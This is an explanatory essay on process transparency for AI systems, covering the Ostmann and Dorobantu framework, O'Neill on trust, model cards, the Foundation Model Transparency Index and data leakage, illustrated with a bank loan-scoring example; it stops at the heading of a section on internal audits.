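# Process transparency for AI systems: how records of building and governance support trustworthiness and assurance

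## What process transparency is and the two purposes it serves

Process transparency means that people with a stake in an artificial intelligence (AI) system can get information about how it was designed, built, tested, deployed and governed. Its counterpart, system transparency, is access to information about how the system computes its outputs. The definitions used here come from *AI in Financial Services*, by Florian Ostmann and Cosmina Dorobantu (2021). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, commissioned the work from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The examples come from banking, insurance and trading, but little in the definitions is specific to finance.

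When a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, an applicant it refuses may want to know what counted against them, whether the bank had its facts right, and what would change the result. A director on the bank's board may want to know whether the bank should be using the system at all. To judge that, the director needs to know what data the developers used, how the system did in tests, who approved it, and who would notice if it started to go wrong. Even a full answer to one of them would do little to help the other.

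### System logic and process information

Ostmann and Dorobantu sort these answers into two categories. System logic information covers the input variables a system relies on, how it turns them into outputs, and the conditions under which it would produce a particular output. Process information is any other information about the system's design, development and deployment, including how the firm manages its data, how well the system performed in assessments, who is accountable for it, and what training its users had. It comes from every stage of a system's life and varies in detail.

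Their illustration is a credit score with a single input:

Y = 200 + 0.5X

Here Y is the score and X is the applicant's weekly income in pounds. Anyone can read the system's entire logic from this line. Income is the only input, each extra pound adds half a point to a base of 200, and a score of 600 requires an income of £800 a week.

Suppose that the bank lends only to people who score 600 or more, and that its file records the applicant's income as £25,000 a year, or about £480 a week. That income gives a score of 440. A 3% pay rise would add only about seven points, so the applicant can see that it would not be enough. Now suppose that the applicant really earns £800 a week and a clerk mistyped the figure. The refusal is then a mistake even though the formula worked as intended, and nobody could discover the mistake by studying the formula. Ostmann and Dorobantu treat the variable, income,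 as system logic information and the value on file, £480, as process information. They conclude that a complete understanding of any single decision requires both.

The director's questions, such as where the 0.5 came from, are even harder to answer from the equation, because Y = 200 + 0.5X is compatible with many different histories. The developers may have estimated the 0.5 from last year's borrowers or from an old file bought from another lender. They may have tested it on self-employed people, whose incomes vary, or only on people with salaries. A risk committee may have approved the model after an argument, or nobody may have approved it.

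Real scoring models are much more complicated than this. Even experts cannot work out how some of them get from inputs to outputs by reading the model's formal description. Analysts then turn to explainability methods, many of which vary the inputs and observe how the outputs change. These methods often give only an approximate picture. Process information is less affected by this difficulty, since a bank can record who checked the training data however opaque the model is. Such records do not replace an understanding of the model's logic, though, and Ostmann and Dorobantu hold that being unable to scrutinise a model fully can be a reason not to use it.

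The line between the categories is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Ostmann and Dorobantu list source code as an example of process information, but a reader would look there for the system's logic too. It probably makes most sense to treat the rules in the code as system logic, and the record of who changed the code, when and why as process information.

Transparency can also be internal or external, depending on who gets the information. Internal transparency is access for people within the firm that uses the system, from developers and customer service staff up to the board. External transparency is access for people outside the firm, such as customers, shareholders, regulators, academics and the public. Each of the two kinds of information can be shared internally or externally, giving four combinations that the loan example can illustrate.

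| | Inside the firm | Outside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **System logic information** | A customer service agent learns that income is the only input | The refused applicant learns that £800 a week would give a score of 600 |
| **Process information** | The director reads the test results and sees who approved the model | A regulator reads the same test results; the applicant sees the income figure on file |

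"Inside" means inside the firm that uses the system, which is often not the firm that built it. If the bank bought its scoring model from a software company, the model's developers count as outsiders, and the director may have to ask that company for the records.

### Ensuring and demonstrating

Ostmann and Dorobantu give two purposes for process information, which also apply to information about system logic. The first is to ensure that a system is trustworthy and that people use it responsibly, by finding and addressing problems. The second is to demonstrate this to people who were not involved, such as boards, shareholders, customers, and regulators.

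A single record can serve both purposes. Say a developer checks the bank's income data and finds that, for self-employed applicants, staff had entered income from one good month as if it were typical. The developer corrects the entries, re-estimates the model, and records the error, the correction and the new test results. The correction improves the system, and the note helps the next developer avoid undoing it. A year later, an auditor uses the same note as evidence that the bank looks for such errors and acts on them.

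Internal transparency can serve to demonstrate a system's soundness as well as to ensure it. Directors, for example, are inside the firm, but they did not build the scoring system and most could not have, so someone has to demonstrate its soundness to them much as to an outsider.

Ostmann and Dorobantu argue that the two purposes are separate because a firm can achieve one without the other. A bank might build a fair and accurate system but tell nobody how it did so, and customers and other stakeholders might still distrust the system because they lack reliable evidence. That distrust may be enough to block the system's adoption. They present this as a possibility and support it with reasoning rather than data.

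The Apple Card affair is a real but mixed example. In November 2019 the New York State Department of Financial Services began investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, after customers complained on social media that its credit decisions treated women unfairly. According to Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination*, the investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records and written responses, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed underwriting data on about 400,000 New Yorkers. They found no violations of fair lending law. Banking Dive reported that they also found that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined consumers' trust in the credit decisions. The bank's evidence satisfied the regulator, but the people it had turned down had seen none of that evidence. The case is weaker as proof because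 the regulator also blamed customer service, and because finding that a bank broke no lending law is not enough to show that its system deserves trust.

A second reason for wanting demonstration has less to do with winning customers over. Outsiders who cannot see a firm's internal controls also cannot see when the firm drops them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that internal governance in general is necessary, but that a company can scale it back as its priorities shift and hardly anyone outside will know. The paper recommends independent certification, so it has a remedy to promote, but the observation holds whatever one thinks of the remedy. On this view, the customer's distrust is reasonable even when the bank is doing everything right, because the customer would see the same thing if it were not.

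### Trust and trustworthiness

A firm can also appear to demonstrate trustworthiness without ensuring it, by persuading people to trust a system that does not deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* explains why this is worse than no demonstration. Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. O'Neill's example of misplaced trust was Bernard Madoff, the financier to whom supposedly shrewd professionals had entrusted billions of dollars. Misplaced mistrust is also harmful. Parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles exposed their own and other people's children to the disease.

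The target should therefore be "well placed trust and well placed mistrust" rather than more trust. This target comes from *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing note that O'Neill wrote with the head of Citi's UK business. If a bank surveyed its customers and found that 80% trusted its scoring system, it would still have to examine the system, and how its staff had built and run it, to find out whether that trust was well placed.

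Some philosophers are more willing to accept trust that goes beyond the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trust is sometimes justified by the good it will do, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house partly to make the teenager more responsible. This argument gives the director little reason to trust a scoring model, because the model will not become more accurate when a board trusts it.

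O'Neill argues that to judge trustworthiness, people should look for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the particular matter at hand. They can do this fairly easily with a newsagent or a neighbour, but with large institutions they have to rely on indirect evidence, which systems of accountability such as audit exist to supply. In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill said that managers, boards and shareholders use this evidence to maintain or improve performance, and that the wider public uses it to decide whom to trust. These two uses closely resemble the pair in Ostmann and Dorobantu's later study.

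O'Neill was more pessimistic than they are about whether one body of evidence can serve both purposes. Her example was the consent form that a patient signs before treatment. The form meets the standard by which others hold the doctor to account, and the signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient often cannot understand the form, so it doesn't help them decide whether to trust the doctor. The same could easily happen with a 300-page model validation report on a bank's website. O'Neill also didn't think that institutions could solve the problem by providing "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". The public needs something simpler than what the experts get, but just as honest.

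### Assurance and the people who depend on it

A good demonstration produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim about a system or organisation, held by someone who did not do the work. The confidence a customer gets from a glossy brochure is not assurance, because it is not justified. Assurance can be stronger or weaker, depending on how much evidence supports it.

Discussions of process transparency regularly refer to auditors, boards of directors and regulators. Auditors, who may work inside or outside a firm, check its records and claims against stated benchmarks and report whether the claims are supported. Boards of directors oversee a firm's managers and are accountable to its shareholders for the results. Regulators are public bodies that set or enforce the rules for an industry and can investigate and penalise firms that break them.

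Auditors mostly supply assurance, while boards and regulators mostly depend on it because of the scale of their task. The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises about 1,500 banking and other financial institutions and nearly 1,800 insurance companies, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). An agency could not rebuild and retest every model that so many firms use, so it has to work largely from what the firms can show.

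*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method for outside assessors. It models the aims of AI assurance on those of financial assurance: to establish trust between the public and the organisations that make or use AI, to catch risks early, and to support compliance with standards and rules. Catching risks early is part of ensuring, so even an assessment meant for outsiders can improve the system. O'Neill would object to the aim of establishing trust, because the public decides whether to trust and an assessor can only provide good grounds for that decision. The method fits this more modest aim, because assessors interview the people involved about the process and also analyse the data, models and experimental results it produced.

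### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary developed over about two years, and its terms are inconsistent even though the Turing Institute contributed at every stage.

David Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), a guide for public-sector teams, already used the phrase "process transparency" and paired it with "outcome transparency". Leslie treats both mainly as matters of justification. A team achieves process transparency when it can show the people affected that concern for ethics, fairness and safety guided the work throughout. Leslie advised teams to gather their records in a single process log and give different audiences different views of it. Ostmann and Dorobantu treat process transparency only as a matter of access. A bank that gave its regulator a complete record of careless work would have process transparency in their sense but not in Leslie's,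 because the bank could not justify how it did the work.

The FCA announced its partnership with the Turing Institute in July 2019 and published a first framework in a blog post, *AI transparency in financial services* (2020). The post separated "model-related" from "process-related" information and put the model's code in the model-related group. It recommended that firms draw up a "transparency matrix" of information types and stakeholder types for each use of AI, and use it to decide whether each group has a good reason to see each type of information. The post named demonstrating trustworthiness as an important function of transparency, and the 2021 study later paired this explicitly with ensuring trustworthiness.

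In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Turing Institute. This guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO has been reviewing it since a new data law passed in June 2025. It mainly covers what a firm should tell a person affected by a decision. One part, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the firm followed good governance practices, from outcome-based ones, which clarify the result in a particular case.

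The ICO's split is almost the same as Ostmann and Dorobantu's for the director's questions, but it treats the applicant's mistyped income differently. The ICO counts the data behind an individual decision as part of the outcome-based explanation, because it concerns that person's result, whereas Ostmann and Dorobantu count it as process information. A bank that promised its customers "information about our process" would therefore have to give the applicant the £480 figure under Ostmann and Dorobantu's scheme but could leave it out under the ICO's.

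## The information itself: what is recorded at each stage of a system's life

Process information ranges from a mistyped income on an applicant's file to a board's approval of a scoring model. The two may be years apart, and different people will ask about them. Ostmann and Dorobantu organise process information in a matrix with nine columns for the stages of a system's life and four rows for levels of information. A firm can use the matrix to see which records it has, and an outsider can use it to decide which ones to ask for.

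### Nine stages and four levels

Five of the stages belong to design and development. A firm defines the problem and makes the business case for using AI. It turns the problem into requirements for the system's design and performance. It acquires data, checks that they suit the task, and prepares them. It then builds the system, which in machine learning often means training several candidate models and choosing the best. In validation, the firm checks that the system meets the requirements, usually by testing it but sometimes by formal proof.

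The other four stages belong to deployment. During integration, the firm connects the system to its other software and trains staff to use it. Operation is everyday use, and monitoring is checking how well the system performs in that use. Finally, the firm updates the system or retires it. If it updates the system, it goes through the earlier stages again.

Real projects rarely follow this order. Developers go back to the data after a bad test, monitoring happens during operation, and some models keep learning from new data. Ostmann and Dorobantu note that there is no agreed list of stages and offer theirs as an illustration. They also point out that AI systems can carry out much of the development, and argue that the stages stay the same when this happens. That seems right, but automation makes records of accountability more important, because a note that software cleaned the data doesn't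 show who is responsible for the result.

The four levels run from concrete to abstract. Substantive information is the content of the work, such as the problem statement, source code, test results, and the data or a summary of them. Procedural information describes how people did the work, for example who helped set the requirements and which checks the analysts ran on the data. Governance information covers who was accountable and who oversaw them. Information on adherence covers whether the work complied with a norm or standard, which may concern content, procedure or governance.

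Suppose that a director of the bank asks whether its scoring model "was tested for bias". Someone could truthfully say yes at any of the four levels:

- Substantive: among past borrowers who repaid their loans, the model would have approved 74% of the men and 71% of the women.
- Procedural: analysts ran the model on 20,000 past loans that the developers had not used to train it.
- Governance: the head of model validation, who does not report to the developers, signed off the test and could have stopped the launch.
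- Adherence: the test followed the bank's fair lending policy.

None of these answers can be inferred from the others. The bank could follow its policy exactly, get the right signature, and still find a gap of 20 points between men and women. The procedural record shows that the test covered only people to whom the bank had already lent money, so any women it had wrongly refused in the past are missing. The director therefore needs the procedural answer to judge how reassuring the substantive figures of 74% and 71% are.

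Questionnaires about AI governance tend to collect more abstract answers. The fairness section of the UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), a self-assessment for organisations, covers whether the organisation has clear definitions of fairness, ways to detect unfair outcomes and processes for monitoring them, and how often it reviews those processes. A bank could give the best answer to every question in this section even if its model produced unfair outcomes for women, because none of the questions covers what the checks found. This is reasonable in a tool for assessing management practices, but a director who received the completed form would still need the test results to judge whether the model was fair.

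### A loan-eligibility system in the matrix

The table below fills in nine of the 36 cells, one for each stage, for an invented system. The bank has replaced its one-line formula with a model that uses income, credit utilisation (the share of available credit a person has used) and about 30 other inputs.

| Stage | Level | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Governance | Minutes in which the lending committee approves the project and makes the head of consumer lending accountable for it | Committee secretary |
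| Requirements | Substantive | A specification that no more than 3% of approved applicants may default within a year | Product manager |
| Data | Procedural | A note on how analysts selected 200,000 past loans and corrected the incomes of self-employed borrowers | Head of data |
| Building | Procedural | A comparison of three candidate models, with the reasons for rejecting two of them | Lead developer |
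| Validation | Substantive | Test results showing that 2.6% of the past borrowers whom the model would have approved defaulted within a year | Head of model validation |
| Integration | Procedural | A list of loan officers who have completed training on when to overrule the model | Training manager |
| Operation | Substantive | One applicant's recorded income of £480 a week, with the resulting score and decision | Customer service manager |
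| Monitoring | Adherence | An audit finding that the quarterly checks followed the bank's policy on model risk | Head of internal audit |
| Updating | Governance | Signed approvals for each new version of the model | Chief risk officer |

Many of these records make sense only alongside others. A default rate of 2.6% is a pass because the specification set the limit at 3%, so someone who had only the test results could not tell whether that rate was acceptable. The approvals in the last row would mean little if the chief risk officer had never seen any test results.

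Nine people hold these nine records, and a real bank would have many such systems. The *AI Management Essentials tool* therefore begins with an "AI system record", an inventory of the documents and other resources that relate to an organisation's AI systems. The inventory can be as simple as a collection of files on a shared drive. The tool also covers what proportion of systems the inventory includes, whether the organisation has a set process for adding new ones, and how often someone reviews it.

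### Which cells the common documents fill

Few organisations write their records one matrix cell at a time. Most use standard documents, and Ostmann and Dorobantu observe that many of these cover only part of the matrix or serve only some readers. The table shows where six common types fit in the matrix. Practice varies, so the last column describes what a typical example leaves out.

| Document | What it records | Main cells | What it usually leaves out |
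|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it | Data: substantive and procedural | Who approved the data for this use; every later stage |
| Model card | A model's purpose, training data, test results, limitations and possible biases | Problem definition, data and validation: substantive | Who signed off the model; which candidates lost; how a particular firm uses it |
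| System card | A developer's tests of a released system and the safeguards around it | Validation and integration: substantive, some procedural | Conditions at the firm that uses the system; disagreements before release |
| Impact assessment | Possible consequences of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse | Problem definition and requirements: substantive | What happened after launch |
| Decision log | Each important choice, the options, the reasons and who decided | Any stage: procedural and governance | The underlying data and test results |
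| Change record | What changed in the system, when and why | Updating: substantive and procedural | Reasons for the original design |

Researchers proposed datasheets and model cards in 2018 and 2019. Both formats describe a dataset or model for someone who may want to use it, which helps explain why the governance row is so empty. A developer choosing a model to download wants to know what it does and where it fails, and has little use for the name of the manager who approved it. That name is more useful to a director or auditor, but the formats were not designed for them.

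Most of these documents also leave out rejected alternatives. Suppose one of the bank's rejected models used the applicant's postcode and predicted defaults slightly better than the chosen model, but the team dropped it because it refused many more people from poor districts. The chosen model's card would probably not mention postcodes at all. The card would look much the same if the team had instead dropped a fairer model because it was slightly less accurate. Only the decision log, or the comparison in the "Building" row of the bank's table, would show which happened. The decision log is also the one of the six documents that outsiders are least likely to see, since it records doubts and disagreements that a firm may not want to publish.

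### How much the leading developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index regularly scores how much developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

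The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On average, companies earned 27% of the available points for resources, 46% for the model and 49% for its use.

The data stage was the weakest. On the five indicators about the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, the average score was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. For validation, companies disclosed plenty of substantive information but much less about procedure. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only two published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without being able to do the task, so this omission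 makes the published results hard to interpret. Companies also disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model.

For the updating stage, all 13 companies published a log of changes, but at least six did not explain how they number and withdraw versions. Disclosure about governance was again poor on the most direct measure, with only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosing how they organise the staff who develop and deploy their main model. The index has a few other governance indicators, including one on whether any body reviews a model before deployment. None of the index's 100 indicators covers the designs that a company considered and dropped.

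The index is an imperfect measure of process transparency because some of its points are for system logic information, such as a model's architecture. It also counts only public information, so a company that scores 14 may keep excellent records for its own staff and directors.

### Whether disclosure has got worse

The average score in 2024 was 58, so it appears to have fallen by 17 points in a year. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports the fall but notes that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers derived the other 36 from old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

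Changes in the companies and the method would also have lowered the average, even if no company had become more secretive. The 2025 edition scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Such reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers had to compile, partly because a company can use its report to release information for the first time.

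Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions removes part of the problem. Seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The questions still differed between the two years.

The clearest evidence comes from individual facts that companies stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but it gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Changes in scoring cannot explain these cases. They make it likely that some large developers became less open, but there are too few of them to show by how much, and the 17-point fall should not be taken as an estimate of that change.

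### Model cards on Hugging Face

The index covers a few large companies. The best evidence on other developers comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share millions of models, each of which can have a model card. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, began with a snapshot of 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through an open-source tool that gathers the information on a model's page into a standard, machine-readable inventory called an AI bill of materials. They counted how many of the inventory's fields the tool filled.

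Nearly all the models had basic identification, and 73% had a licence, but the model card fields were on average only 19.5% complete. The inventories listed training datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17%, and a safety risk assessment for 10%. Almost every inventory had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. Models that were well documented in one respect also tended to be well documented in others. Among models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, 49% listed limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

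The tool reported 0% for some fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and compliance with standards. These zeros reflect the tool's limitations more than the cards' contents. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, included a close reading of 18 popular cards. Twelve of them, including the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which rated 100 cards, found that about 60% covered uses for which the model was unsuitable. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Its low but non-zero figures may be somewhat too low for the same reason.

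The choice of models also affects the results. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licence audit, covered 1.9 million Hugging Face models with no minimum number of downloads. Only 7.1% named their training datasets in the page's metadata, far below the 39% that Erfan and colleagues found. The gap is probably due in large part to the many models that hardly anyone uses, whose makers had little reason to describe them. The 39% is more relevant to a firm choosing a model, but it is still low.

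*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 model cards by hand and found only a weak positive correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so a complete card is only weak evidence of a good model.

### When a supplier built the model

These gaps matter most to firms that use models they did not build. Suppose the bank licenses a language model to read applicants' payslips and work out their income. The supplier went through the same stages of design and development that the bank would have, so the same cells exist, but the supplier holds the records. Ostmann and Dorobantu apply all four levels to work done outside the firm. They also add an item to the governance row on how the firm and its supplier divide accountability. For the bank, this might be a contract clause about who must act if the model misreads payslips.

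The *AI Management Essentials tool* has several questions about suppliers. One is whether the organisation always, sometimes or never asks for and receives their documentation. Another is whether it has records of "the full extent of the data" used to train the models it buys. A third is about due diligence on that data, which may include reviewing the results of the supplier's own bias audits. Very few users of large language models could have complete records of the training data, because most developers disclose little about it.

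Choosing a model that anyone can download does not guarantee access to records of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Complete records are possible, however, and Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), the data and the training code.

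The supplier may not have the records either, because many models are adaptations of someone else's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced how about two million Hugging Face models were derived from one another, found that documentation becomes sparser with each round of adaptation. Nearly every adapted model had a model card, but about 30% of those cards contained a phrase indicating that software had generated them. If the bank's supplier had fine-tuned an already adapted model, the bank might have to go back through two or three developers to find out what was in the original data.

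The bank also cannot assume that the records it obtained for one version will exist for the next. *What Carries Forward* (2026) compared what developers disclosed about training data across successive releases of the same model families. Meta named the data sources for the first version of Llama and gave the proportion drawn from each. Later versions scored lower on disclosure of how Meta acquired the data, even when disclosure of how it processed the data improved. The bank therefore has to ask all its questions again when its supplier moves to a new version.

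The bank can fill some of the empty cells itself. It can run the model on a few thousand payslips whose correct incomes it already knows, and keep the results as its own validation record. It can also document how it integrated the model, what the model does in operation, and who may switch it off. But testing will not show why the supplier chose its data, what it tried and rejected, or who approved the release. The bank has to get those records from the supplier, and is in the strongest position to demand them before it signs the contract.

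Suppliers don't have complete records either. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the index, say they lack information from their business customers about how much those customers use the models and for what. The bank's monitoring data may therefore be the best record of how the payslip reader treats real applicants, but the supplier will see it only if the bank shares it.

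## How process information helps people find and fix problems

Process information improves an AI system only when somebody learns from writing or reading it, and then changes the system or how people use it. Writing a record makes its author think about a choice. Colleagues can then use the record to challenge that choice, staff can use it to trace a later fault to its cause, and new users can learn from it what the system was not built for.

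### Six areas of concern

Ostmann and Dorobantu sort the problems into six areas and argue that process information matters in all of them. The table gives an example from the bank for each area.

| Area | What could go wrong | A record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System performance | The model misses more defaults than its test results suggested | How analysts separated the test loans from the training loans |
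| Compliance | The model unlawfully disadvantages women | Test results for men and women, and checks on the quality of the data |
| Competent use and human oversight | The mortgage team uses a model built for small personal loans | The model's intended purpose and the loans it was tested on |
| Explanations | A refused applicant cannot find out what the decision rested on | The income and other data on the applicant's file |
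| Responsiveness | Nobody corrects the mistyped income | Instructions for handling complaints, and a log of corrections |
| Social and economic impact | Seasonal workers lose access to credit | Approval rates by type of work |

These problems are not unique to AI, but one model makes far more decisions than any loan officer, so an unnoticed error does more damage.

### Thinking a choice through by writing it down

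People building a model make many choices without noticing that they are choices. An analyst preparing the bank's 200,000 past loans might delete every record that has no income, out of habit. To complete the datasheet's section on data cleaning, the analyst counts the deleted records and finds 9,000, most of them for seasonal workers. The model would have learned almost nothing about these workers without those records, so the analyst restores them and works out the missing incomes from bank statements.

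Writing documentation helps authors find problems if the questions are specific and the authors know the work well and can still change it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says one goal of creating a datasheet is to help people anticipate ethical issues with the data. That hope fails if the datasheet is written the night before launch, when changes are hard to make and authors are more likely to look for a justification than a mistake.

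The wording of the questions matters too. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, found good reasons to copy aerospace engineers' use of checklists, but warned that people can apply a checklist blindly. They advise avoiding yes-or-no questions and having engineers describe how they assessed a risk. An analyst can quickly answer "Did you check for missing data?" but has to go back to the data to answer "Which records did you remove, and whose were they?"

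People need a reason to answer even good documentation questions properly. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research showing that machine learning documentation often lacks a clear purpose or organisational incentives. If the bank rewards analysts only for finishing models quickly, they will probably write as little as they can.

### Letting a colleague challenge the choice

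A record's author can think hard about a choice and still get it wrong. A colleague may see the mistake if the record describes the choice precisely enough to disagree with. Data leakage is a good example of such a mistake because it inflates a model's test results and often leaves no sign in them.

Developers normally test a model on cases it did not see in training, because it could otherwise score well from memory. Leakage occurs when this test is no longer fair, for instance because information from the test cases reached the model during training.

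Suppose that the bank's analysts set aside 20,000 loans for testing, of which 1,000 ended in default. They chose these loans at random, and some borrowers had taken out several loans. As a result, 250 of the 1,000 defaults belong to people who also appear in the training data. The model flags 230 of these 250, largely because it has memorised the borrowers, but only 450 of the other 750. Its overall score is:

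(230 + 450) / 1,000 = 68%

The bank wants to use the model on new customers, and the model catches 450 of the 750 defaults in that group, or 60%. The bank expects to miss 32 of every 100 defaults but will miss 40, so it will make a quarter more bad loans than it planned for.

Neither the 68% score nor the model's formula reveals the error, but the procedural record includes a note that the analysts split the data by loan. A colleague who reads the note can ask whether any borrower has loans in both the training and test sets. If so, the analysts can put all of each borrower's loans in the same set, then train and test the model again. Without the note, the bank would have to wait for real customers to default before it could discover the error, which could take a year.

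*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts eight types of leakage into three groups. In the first, the developers fail to keep training and test data apart. In the second, the model uses an input that it should not have. One study, for example, predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they were taking drugs for it. In the third, the test cases differ from the cases the researchers want to make claims about, as when they test a forecast on data from before the training period. A reader could spot the blood pressure drugs from a list of the model's inputs, which is system logic information. To spot most of the other types, a reader would need to know the procedure.

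### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews in which researchers had identified leakage in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a web page that continues the list, listed 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers as of its May 2024 update. These totals are best read as a minimum, particularly since most reviewers read only the papers and did not examine the code. They do not show how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a representative sample of research. The problem persists in research on cancer biomarkers, where the review *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* describes leakage as a recurring reason why impressive results fail to hold up in new groups of patients.

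Kapoor and Narayanan also checked how correcting the errors affects a field's conclusions. They chose civil war prediction, where researchers believed that complex machine learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. A search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their complete code and data.

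Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four appeared in top-ten journals for political science and international relations. In one, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

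After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage in area under the curve fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The area under the curve is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of civil war than to a randomly chosen case of peace, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions that requires researchers to argue that their results are free of leakage. They applied the sheet to the four flawed papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. This was an easy test because they had designed the sheet and already knew what was wrong. It shows that accurate answers would reveal the leaks, but not that the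 original researchers would have given them.

They also acknowledge that a reviewer cannot verify the answers without the code and data, and that a false answer may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have been suspicious. They add that subtle leaks may get through where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. At a bank, the colleague who spots the problem may also be junior to the person who caused it, a difficulty that journals mostly don't have.

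### Tracing a fault to its cause

Some faults appear only after launch. Suppose that in March the bank starts refusing twice as many applicants who are paid weekly. The cause could be a change in the applicants, the scoring model, or the software that reads their payslips. The change record shows that the supplier updated the payslip reader on 3 March, and the daily logs show that refusals rose the next day. Staff then run February's payslips through both versions and find that the new one treats weekly pay as monthly pay.

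Staff used the records to work out where to look, and the comparison confirmed the cause. The same logs let the bank find everyone it had wrongly refused after 3 March and reconsider their applications. Tracing therefore matters for explanations and responsiveness as well as for performance.

To do this, the bank needs version numbers, dates and stored inputs, which someone must have decided to keep before any sign of trouble. Raji and colleagues note that AI developers often struggle to establish where a large dataset came from, or to link a model's output to any written requirement. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed the format, cites a finding that many practitioners look first at the data when a model has problems, but that the source can be hard to identify.

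Complete records may not be enough to find the cause of a fault, because a machine learning model mixes its sources of data. Changing one input can alter the effect of all the others, which Raji and colleagues discuss as "Change Anything Change Everything". If the bank had retrained its scoring model in the same week as the payslip update, staff would have found two possible causes in the change record, and the fault might have come from the combination.

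### Telling later users what the system was not built for

The bank's mortgage team might want to use the scoring model, which already works well for personal loans. According to its documentation, the developers tested it only on loans of up to £10,000, repaid within three years. Knowing this, the team can choose another model or test this one on past mortgages first. Raji and colleagues take the idea of "intended use" from the rules for medical devices, where a tongue depressor needs far less control than a brain implant. They argue that the risks of software also depend on its use, since an algorithm that identifies cats carries very different risks when used to identify tumours.

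Such a warning helps only if the developer can foresee the later use and the user reads it. *Information Flow* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, gives the example of an employer that uses an AI system to help with hiring. The employer may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. A developer who knows little about such uses may describe the system's limitations inaccurately. The mortgage team should therefore report what it finds to the model's developers, so they can correct the documentation for the next team.

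Model cards also tend to favour details of development over information that would support reuse, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The paper also cites evidence of a significant gap between the performance that providers claim and what independent users get. A card that doesn't mention mortgages is therefore no evidence that the model can handle them.

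### An internal audit in five steps

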